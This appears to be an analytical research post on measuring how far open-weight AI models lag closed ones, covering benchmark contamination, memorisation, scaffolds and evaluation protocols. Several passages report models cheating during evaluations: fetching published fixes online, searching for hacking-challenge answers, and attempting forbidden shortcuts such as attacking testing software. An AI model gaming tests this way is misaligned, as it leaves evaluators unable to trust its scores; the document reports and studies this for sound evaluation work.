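CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 allow a closer comparison because CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers and used one basic scaffold for its software tests. Those tests were the public SWE-bench Verified and the held-out PortBench, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated. CAISI cites PortBench to dispute Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.2's coding ability lies roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. The table shows how far three closed models lead GLM-5.2.

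| Closed model | SWE-bench Verified, points | PortBench, points | SWE-bench Verified, log-odds | PortBench, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7 | 36.3 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.3 | 38.4 | 1.04 | 1.73 |

Opus 4.8's lead grows from 12 points on the public test to 19 on the private one, which might suggest that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions. But both models score much higher on SWE-bench Verified, so log-odds give a fairer comparison:

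> SWE-bench Verified: ln(87.1 / 12.9) − ln(75.3 / 24.7) = 1.91 − 1.11 = 0.80
>
> PortBench: ln(60.7 / 39.3) − ln(41.7 / 58.3) = 0.43 + 0.34 = 0.77

Measured this way, the lead doesn't grow, so a wider gap in points on a private test doesn't by itself prove contamination.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 grows from 0.34 on the public test to 1.60 on the private one, far more than chance would explain. At the average rate of progress on CAISI's scale, that increase is worth about four months. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 does not grow. If leaked questions had raised only GLM-5.2's public score, both gaps should have grown.

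The two closed models also swap places, with Opus 4.8 leading GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailing it by 17 on PortBench. GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at translating programs, or Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 may both have had an advantage on the public test, either from leaked answers or from more practice at fixing bugs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores show no special advantage for open-weight models either. In CAISI's results, it scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scored 73% and 41%.

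This comparison is rough. Given the margins of error, Opus 4.8's lead could have grown or shrunk by about 0.6 between the two tests, or roughly two months of progress. The log-odds formula also assumes that a model either solves a task or fails it, but CAISI scores PortBench by the share of hidden tests that the translated program passes. A model that passes 40% of the tests for every program therefore gets the same score as one that translates 40% of the programs perfectly and fails every test on the rest.

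### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified has become a poor test of closed models too. OpenAI created it in 2024 and had stopped reporting scores on it by February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details the models hadn't been given. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorized some of the fixes. Gemini reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, from just the task's ID, and Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

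Memorization is especially useful on this benchmark because many of its tests are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests call a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django.

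The flawed tasks in that audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. But when Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code without internet access, it solved 458 of 492 tasks, or 93%. Some of those successes may come from memory, though a strong model can also guess from a project's existing code what the tests will require.

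None of this shows whether open-weight or closed models gained more, because OpenAI tested only closed ones. Developers also handle leaked questions differently. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looked for problems that Opus 4.7 might have memorised and left them out of its headline scores. If another developer keeps such problems in, its score isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it found fewer and milder leaks, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the faults can lower or raise a model's score.

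### Do open-weight models remember more?

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one open-weight model and three closed ones on SWE-bench Verified after disguising the software projects. A translation program replaced familiar names with invented ones, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and converted the model's commands back to the original names before running them. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered functions and rewrote some of the code near each bug without changing what it did. A model that understands the code should still be able to repair it, but one that relies on remembered names and file locations should do worse.

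| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 0.58 |

The open-weight model's score fell the least, so its lead over GPT-5.4 mini grew from 26 points to 31. Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which probably exaggerates its drop.

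DeepSeek's smaller drop in score doesn't prove that it memorized less. It explores projects at length, and on the disguised ones it took twice as many actions and read three and a half times as much text. It might have lost many more points under a strict token budget.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder. They used 110 bugs from after GPT-5.4 mini's release, and the model solved 19 (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. But chance could easily hide a real effect in a sample this small. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise, and a similar drop here would be only about five bugs.

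*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports larger losses for two newer open-weight models in a different test. When researchers slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. Kimi also listed four vocal ranges that the hidden test for a music task checks, although the instructions don't mention them. These results can't show whether closed models would have lost as much. If closed models would have lost less, and if other benchmarks are affected in the same way, the three-month lag Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro is too short.

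Other methods have found memorised questions in both open and closed models. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) made models answer mathematics problems without writing out reasoning, since a model that still gets the answer right may be remembering it. Qwen2.5-Math, an open-weight model, showed severe memorisation on two public benchmarks. The method also detected contamination in closed GPT models, although GPT-5.1 showed no sign of it.

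Another way to check for leaked multiple-choice questions is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in, as *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did. A model can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so success suggests that it has seen the question. Three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written ones.

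Such methods are better at finding contamination than at measuring how much it raised a score. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify what closed models trained on, so comparisons between model families aren't definitive. A more direct method is to write new questions that match a public test and compare scores on the two sets. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of this kind in which many leading models scored only slightly lower on the new questions. Models with larger drops tended to reproduce the public questions word for word more readily, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36). Subtracting the same number of points from every open-weight model would therefore underrate many of them.

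### Looking up the answer during the test

Internet access can distort the gap much more. Liu and Han allowed it in their early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), compared with only 4 of 445 for Claude models. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, while those that never used the network passed 71% of the time. Liu and Han discarded all these results and blocked internet access for the rest of the study.

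If fetching the fix raised the chance of success from 71% to 96%, it added about 18 points to the DeepSeek and Qwen models' average and almost nothing to Claude's. That gain is larger than Claude Opus 5.5's offline lead of 10–12 points over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks. The effect may be smaller, because the models may have fetched fixes for some tasks they would have solved anyway.

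Closed models look up answers too. When CAISI searched its older test records in 2025, it found that only OpenAI's models had succeeded this way, although the records also included DeepSeek and Alibaba models. GPT-5 found solutions to hacking challenges online three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read the repaired code in two of 498 tasks, which could have raised its score by at most 0.4 points.

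More recent closed models often try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes attempted a forbidden shortcut in its hacking tests, such as searching for a solution online or attacking the testing software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't try more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence. AISI reads the transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores.

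An agent that searches the web can find benchmark answers during a test, and testers can't prevent this by disconnecting it from the internet, as they can with a coding agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such agents on medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Gemini Deep Research, a closed system, visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Tongyi Deep Research, an open-weight agent, found both for about 3% of the full set. The comparison is rough because the systems search differently and the samples differ, but the closed system had far more chances to copy here. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks of this kind raised scores by up to 4%.

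### What happens on newer tests

Open-weight models often stay fairly close to closed models on tests too new to have leaked, which would be unlikely if they owed their scores mainly to leaked questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on four agent benchmarks chosen partly because they were new. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using a different set of benchmarks that included PortBench.

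However, new public tests don't stay uncontaminated for long. One of the four was DeepSWE, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse on altered tasks. Cloutier and colleagues also warn that developers can train on environments that closely mimic public tests. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly for this reason and partly because Anthropic's products are better.

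Results on less prominent tests are mixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results on MathErrataBench, in which models look for errors in mathematics papers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, found 51.5% of the errors, about as many as Claude Opus 5.5 (53.8%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (51.9%), although Fable ran at a medium reasoning setting and GLM at its maximum. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, about 26 points more than GLM.

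Lambert finds open-weight models unexpectedly strong on many little-known benchmarks but very far behind on a few unusual ones, such as ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, which sets novel machine-learning problems. Training on similar tasks explains both results better than leaked answers, which wouldn't account for the strong scores on little-known tests. Practice at common kinds of work carries over to new questions of the same kind but not to unfamiliar problems. If such training is the main cause, new questions for a familiar type of test won't show how far behind the models are on other work.

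## How does the choice of tasks and models change the answer?

When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, it was either about two months or more than eight months behind closed models, depending on the tests. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22 benchmarks. CAISI interpreted those scores as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

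DeepSeek was more modest about V4 Pro than CAISI's reading of its data suggests. It wrote that the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which put it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. Counting from the release of GPT-5.2 gives a lag of 4.4 months. In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the policy analyst Chris McGuire applied DeepSeek's concession, which covered only reasoning, to the model as a whole and found it broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead.

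DeepSeek also made a private coding test of 30 tasks from its own engineers' work. V4 Pro passed 67% of them, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. Thirty tasks are too few to distinguish models that close, but even on DeepSeek's own test, V4 Pro appears to lag by well over two months.

### Three benchmarks out of nine

CAISI published V4 Pro's scores on nine benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and FrontierScience has olympiad and research problems in the sciences. PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025 are school math competitions.

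| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% | 17 |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | −1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | −2 |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | −2 |
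| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | −5 |

Nearly all of Opus 4.6's lead comes from the first three rows. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. CAISI's results on those six therefore agree with the two-month reading of DeepSeek's data.

CAISI points out that the three benchmarks at the top are missing from DeepSeek's report, but so are FrontierScience and the three mathematics competitions. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all four of those, so DeepSeek can't simply have left out the tests that made its model look bad. The kind of task seems to matter more. DeepSeek's 22 benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and work with tools, but not hacking or abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2.

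Testing conditions probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. DeepSeek and CAISI both used SWE-bench Verified, on which DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro in its own scaffold with up to 500 steps, while CAISI ran both models in a common scaffold with a fixed token budget and found a gap of 5 points. Even if none of that gap is due to chance, it equals less than a month of progress on CAISI's scale. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 Pro are practically the same.

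### What equal weighting does

CAISI sorted its benchmarks into five equally weighted domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Of the nine benchmarks above, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each the only one in their domain, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench counts for a tenth. The three benchmarks with large gaps therefore make up half the total, while each mathematics competition makes up a fifteenth.

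If models take the same tests, CAISI's statistical model ranks them by their weighted average score. Other weightings would have given Opus 4.6 a very different lead:

| Weighting | Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Five equal domains, as CAISI did | 7.7 points |
| Five equal domains, without PortBench | 6.6 points |
| Four equal domains, without ARC-AGI-2 | 5.3 points |
| Nine equal benchmarks | 4.8 points |
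| Equal domains, without all three | 0.6 points |

These figures leave out the older benchmarks that CAISI also used to build its scale, so they show the direction of the effect better than its exact size. Weighting domains equally is reasonable for a broad measure of ability, but a score that counts abstract puzzles twice as much as fixing bugs is of little use to a bank that wants help with its software.

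The weights also make it hard to compare CAISI's two estimates. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a benchmark about building cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model four months newer than the one V4 Pro had matched. But on the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity used to test both models, their scores never differed by much more than 2 points, and V4 Pro was ahead on two. GLM-5.2 did do better at hacking, scoring 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six probably comes from the change of benchmarks.

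### Objections to CAISI's comparison

Outsiders can't check PortBench, one of CAISI's private tests, for faulty tasks or repeat the runs, and in May CAISI had only promised a detailed description. But removing PortBench lowers Opus 4.6's lead by just one point. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI took its hacking puzzles from a platform run by Arizona State University and later described that benchmark as public.

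CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used its statistical model to estimate the score for the full set. That estimate has a fifth of the weight in the table above, so if V4 Pro's real score were 5 points higher, Opus 4.6's average lead would fall by one point.

Another objection is that a US government body is judging its country's rivals. CAISI announced its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", which is unlikely to have eased this concern. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. That would have stopped it from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but the original choice could still have been biased, and CAISI cites no public record of the commitment. Its chart comparing the two suites is also selective, because CAISI's half shows only benchmarks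 on which V4 Pro lagged. The eight-month estimate, however, uses the whole suite.

Non-government estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI's general index also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which is consistent with the government agency's estimate of eight months, while the Artificial Analysis index gives a lag of 2.2 months. Eight months is therefore at the high end of the estimates.

The cost comparison is also open to criticism. CAISI first removed American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI can fairly say this is the right comparison for a buyer, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's capability scale and V4 Pro scored 800. But after removing every model with much higher token prices, CAISI was unlikely to find a large price advantage for DeepSeek.

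CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, so its comparison excludes the cost of each model's failures. It also leaves out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly. The result may depend heavily on the kind of work, too. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but only a fifth as much for input it has already processed. This pricing favours V4 Pro in long agent runs, where the scaffold keeps resending the same history.

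### How the lag varies with the task

Different tasks also give different lags for the same model, even when one organisation runs all the tests.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
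| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models | Photographs of furniture | About 7 months |

AISI's short tasks range from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, so harder tasks didn't widen the gap in this test. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at the hardest level, too few to show a modest difference.

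The same chart of results can also be read as showing different lags. AISI matched V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a lag of five months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, placed V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On that reading, the last leading model V4 Pro had matched would be GPT-5, and the lag would be 8.5 months, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on it, but not as far as Opus 4.6. Anthropic released those two models ten weeks apart, so a difference of one release changes the measured lag from four months to almost seven. AISI gave each model ten attempts, which reduces the effect of luck on this network but can't show whether other networks would give the same result. AISI found broadly similar results on its other simulations, but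 it has only a few.

#### Why long tasks can widen a gap

Small differences in per-step success compound over a long task. A model that completes each step 97% of the time finishes a 32-step attack 38% of the time, while a model at 94% per step finishes it 14% of the time.

This alone doesn't lengthen the lag in months. An older closed model that also managed 94% per step would finish 14% of the attacks, so the open-weight model would match it on both short and long tasks. The lag grows only if long tasks require something that short ones don't, and the open-weight model is worse at it than the closed model it matches on short tasks. For example, it might be worse at recovering from a dead end or at keeping track of what it found many hours earlier.

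A single missing skill could have the same effect. It might make a model fail two or three of 70 separate tasks, but in a chain of steps it can block everything that comes after. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 of The Last Ones looks more like the result of one obstacle than of a steady build-up of errors.

The size of the gap depends on whether unfinished work earns credit. ExploitBench gives points for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it scored 32%, more than half of the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Claude Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20 on average, so counting only finished attacks would make Kimi K3 look incapable of the job. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the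 whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

#### Exploits and furniture

Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity than AISI found on short tasks, which may be because Epoch AI's benchmarks focus more on building attacks. For a study of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a weakness into a working attack. AISI's short tasks also cover areas such as cryptography and working out what an unfamiliar program does.

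A lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index would put GLM-5.3, announced in mid-August, level with models from January or February, around when Opus 4.6 was released. AISI and CAISI had already matched the weaker GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. Open-weight models therefore seem to do worse on Epoch's index than on broader sets of hacking tasks, although the index may also differ in other ways.

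Epoch's furniture test uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds to measure visual and spatial reasoning, which coding and mathematics benchmarks barely test. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If that rise was steady, a model seven months behind would have scored about 44% when the leader scored 80%. With 60 photographs, chance alone can move a score by about 6 points, equivalent to a little over a month of progress at that pace. The test is too small to measure the lag precisely, but it suggests that an estimate of four months is too short for some kinds of visual work.

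### Tests that are too easy

Saturated tests can hide a gap too. GPT-5.5 is far ahead of V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, yet both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024. The problem is worst when a tester simply averages the scores. On CAISI's six benchmarks outside mathematics, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 21 points. Adding the three mathematics competitions reduces that average lead to 14 points. CAISI's statistical model avoids most of this effect.

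DeepSeek's own results show that a harder test can reveal a gap that an easier one misses. Its suite includes two sets of competition mathematics, Apex and the easier Apex Shortlist. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 90.2% to 78.1% on Apex Shortlist but trails it by 38.3% to 54.1% on Apex. Gemini 3.1 Pro is about level with V4 Pro on Apex Shortlist and leads it by 23 points on Apex. Someone who used only Apex Shortlist would have concluded that V4 Pro had caught up in competition mathematics.

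### Old models in new papers

Testers also decide which models represent a family, and academic researchers often use old ones. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing on Epoch AI's index.

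That difference equals about nine months of progress at the recent rate, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. It is also larger than the 8 points by which Epoch AI estimates open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026. A researcher who tests an old closed model may therefore be testing a weaker model than the best open-weight one available at the time.

The median shortfall depends on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read give test dates. For the others, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median shortfall to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a known score, the median shortfall is 3.52 points, or about three months.

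The true figure for all papers could be higher than 3.52, because researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to use recent models. It could also be close to 3.52 if most papers take longer than 180 days to appear. A positive shortfall proves little, because nobody can test a model better than the best one available. It is more useful to know that the shortfall is often large, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that it has been growing by about 4 points a year.

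Some researchers test a weaker version even when a stronger one from the same family is available. In 4,014 papers, the stronger version had come out within 90 days of the one tested and scored a median of 12.63 points higher. But 2,588 of those papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which differs by one day, excludes that pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

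#### Comparing a new model with an old one

A model's age affects a comparison between two families in the same way as unequal elicitation. The measured gap shifts against the family whose tested model is further below its best available model. Suppose a researcher in late November 2025 compares GPT-5, at 150 points on Epoch's index, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142. GPT seems to be 8 points ahead, which is as large as the gap between closed and open-weight models. But Claude Opus 4.5 was already available at 149.9 points, and testing it would have reduced GPT-5's lead to 0.1 points. A researcher who compared Opus 4.5 with an old GPT model would have found a large lead for Claude.

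The same thing happens between open-weight and closed models. On CAISI's weighted average, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 8 points and GPT-5.5 by 20. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 was eleven weeks old and GPT-5.5 was one day old. A reader who takes the closed models in DeepSeek's table for the current frontier will think the gap is much smaller than it was, though DeepSeek could hardly have included GPT-5.5 in its report. The choice of closed model affects the lag in months less, because that lag depends on which older closed model V4 Pro had matched, not on the newest one.

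A model's name doesn't fully identify what a researcher tested either. *DeepSeek-V4* gives separate results for V4 Pro with reasoning off and at its maximum. On a February 2026 mathematics competition, the score is 31.7% with reasoning off and 95.2% at the maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference is only 7 points. A paper that compared "DeepSeek V4 Pro" with reasoning off to a closed model with reasoning on would find a large gap in mathematics. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of papers on models with a reasoning mode say whether it was on, counting only papers whose full text they could check.

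## Which test protocol gives a gap that can be trusted?

Testers can set up a comparison between models in four main ways. Each answers a different question and leaves a different bias.

| Design | Question it answers | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold | How do the models compare in this particular software? | The scaffold may suit one model better |
| Each model in its native scaffold | Which finished product works better? | The score includes the developer's software |
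| Several scaffolds, each run with every model | How much does the gap depend on the scaffold, and how large is it at each model's best? | Luck inflates the best scores, and a model may suit none of the scaffolds |
| Equal tuning effort for every model | How far apart are the models after the same amount of work on each? | "Equal" depends on who does the tuning and how they count the effort |

Gundlach and colleagues advise leaderboard designers who want to show how models will do in ordinary use to fix the scaffold to the one people will actually use. If the goal is to show maximum capability, they advise running several scaffolds and taking the best.

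Running every model in several scaffolds gives the most information, as long as the tester reports the gap in each scaffold as well as the gap between the best scores. An average over models can hide how much the scaffold affects one of them. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models from Chinese developers in four scaffolds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with four attempts per task. Averaged over the models, the best scaffold led the next by only 1.3 points. But one model, MiniMax, scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, far more than chance would explain with that many attempts.

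### Why "take the best scaffold" needs equal tries

Suppose a model does equally well in four scaffolds, but its score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. The tester runs each scaffold once and reports the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3 points too high, although no scaffold is better than another. The general rule is

> expected best score = true score + c × standard deviation

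where c is 0.56 for two tries, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. A tester who tries ten scaffolds with Claude and two with Kimi therefore adds 4.6 points to Claude's score and 1.7 to Kimi's, which widens the gap by 3 points through luck alone.

Taking the best of four runs for each model raises both scores equally, on average, only if the scores vary by the same amount between runs. In Liu and Han's experiments, reruns of the Claude Opus models agreed more closely than reruns of the others. If a closed model's score varies by 1 point and an open-weight model's by 3, taking the best of four makes the gap about 2 points too small.

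The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. *HarnessCompass* (2026), which uses AI to improve scaffolds automatically, tunes the scaffold on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tests it on the other 450. Separating the tasks keeps lucky results during tuning from inflating the final score. But a model given more tries is still more likely to end up with a scaffold that really suits it, so every model also needs the same number of tries.

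Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this problem for tuned prompts. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, then reported the best prompt's score on the same questions used to select it. On average, these scores were 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value. But that reference is close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts, since a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The best prompt may well be better than the average one, so part of the excess could be a real difference between prompts.

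A fairer estimate comes from picking a prompt on half the questions, scoring it on the other half and repeating this ten times. This gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the simple method. Luck therefore probably added less than a point here, which is enough to reverse a close ranking but not a large gap.

### Can anyone define equal effort?

One objection to the fourth design is that equal effort has no clear definition. For an engineer who has used Claude for a year, an hour of work with Claude isn't equal to a first hour with GLM. Measuring effort in money gives cheaper models more attempts, and measuring it in attempts ignores how long each one took.

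With automatic tuning, testers can define more clearly what they are measuring. Zhang and colleagues treat the tuning program and its budget as part of what they are testing. They want to know how well the prompt that the program returns for a given number of tokens scores on new questions. They repeat the measurement at four budgets, from 500,000 tokens to 6.5 million. Testers could do the same for scaffolds and compare two models at every budget.

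The protocol must also specify which model tunes the scaffolds. In *HarnessCompass*, GPT-5.4 attempts the tasks, reads the transcripts and rewrites the scaffold. If each model tunes its own scaffold, the stronger model also gets better tuning, but if GPT tunes all of them, the resulting scaffolds may favour GPT models.

Equal tuning also doesn't produce equal gains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that one automatic method improved Claude Haiku 4.5 more than Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ten new versions of a scaffold on 89 tasks. The best tied with the original at 70.8%, and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. Unequal gains don't make the comparison unfair, since a model that gains little may already have been close to its best.

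The objection matters much less once further tuning stops helping. A tester can tune each model until several rounds in a row bring no improvement, then report the hours spent and how much the last day of work added to each score. If the last day added only 0.2 points for each model, the difference in hours hardly matters, but if it added 5 points for one of them, the gap isn't ready to publish. The objection is strongest against small gaps, because a few more hours on one model could reverse them.

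Scaffold tuning may help little on some benchmarks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that automatic tuning gained little on new tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and did no better than spending the same budget on more attempts. On long games, however, tuning beat a simple search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) recommends counting tuning and extra attempts against the same budget, so that a benefit from more attempts isn't mistaken for a better scaffold.

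### The checks, in order

Whichever design they choose, testers can catch most of the problems described so far with seven checks.

1. Commit to the tasks, settings and scoring rules in advance. Arjmandi's study of native scaffolds shows why the scoring rules matter. A planning document from June 2026 counted any attempt that ran out of time as a failure, but the study itself graded whatever code existed at that point. The change decided whether Opus 4.8 scored higher in deepagents or in Anthropic's own software. Arjmandi discloses it, so readers can work out both results.

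2. Include held-out tasks, or tasks newer than the models' training data. Arjmandi took the latest documented cutoff date for any model's training data, 31 January 2026, added 30 days, and used only contest problems published after that. The date has to come from the developer. When Arjmandi's software asked a DeepSeek model for its own cutoff, it gave three different answers on different occasions.

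3. Check that the model is the right one and works properly. Reproducing a published score, as CAISI does, catches gross hosting errors, and a few hundred tool calls catch others. The exact version matters too. The "DeepSeek V4 Pro" that Li and colleagues tested has the label 0813, which suggests an August update of the model CAISI tested in April.

4. Match the budgets and plot the score against spending. METR draws such a curve by counting every run still unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the limit may be too low. METR saw this with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which is why it repeated the test with four times the budget. The token counts themselves need checking, because some developers' software includes reused text in the input count and some leaves it out. Arjmandi's software assumed one convention for all of them and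 at first overstated the cost of many deepagents runs by a factor of five to eight.

5. Read transcripts from both sides, looking for tool and hosting faults. METR also uses a language model to scan every run for cheating, and a person reviews the suspicious ones. A fault in the set-up justifies a new attempt, but a wrong answer doesn't. Starace's software followed this rule, repeating attempts that had crashed and never ones that were merely wrong. Whatever the tester repairs for one model has to be repaired for all.

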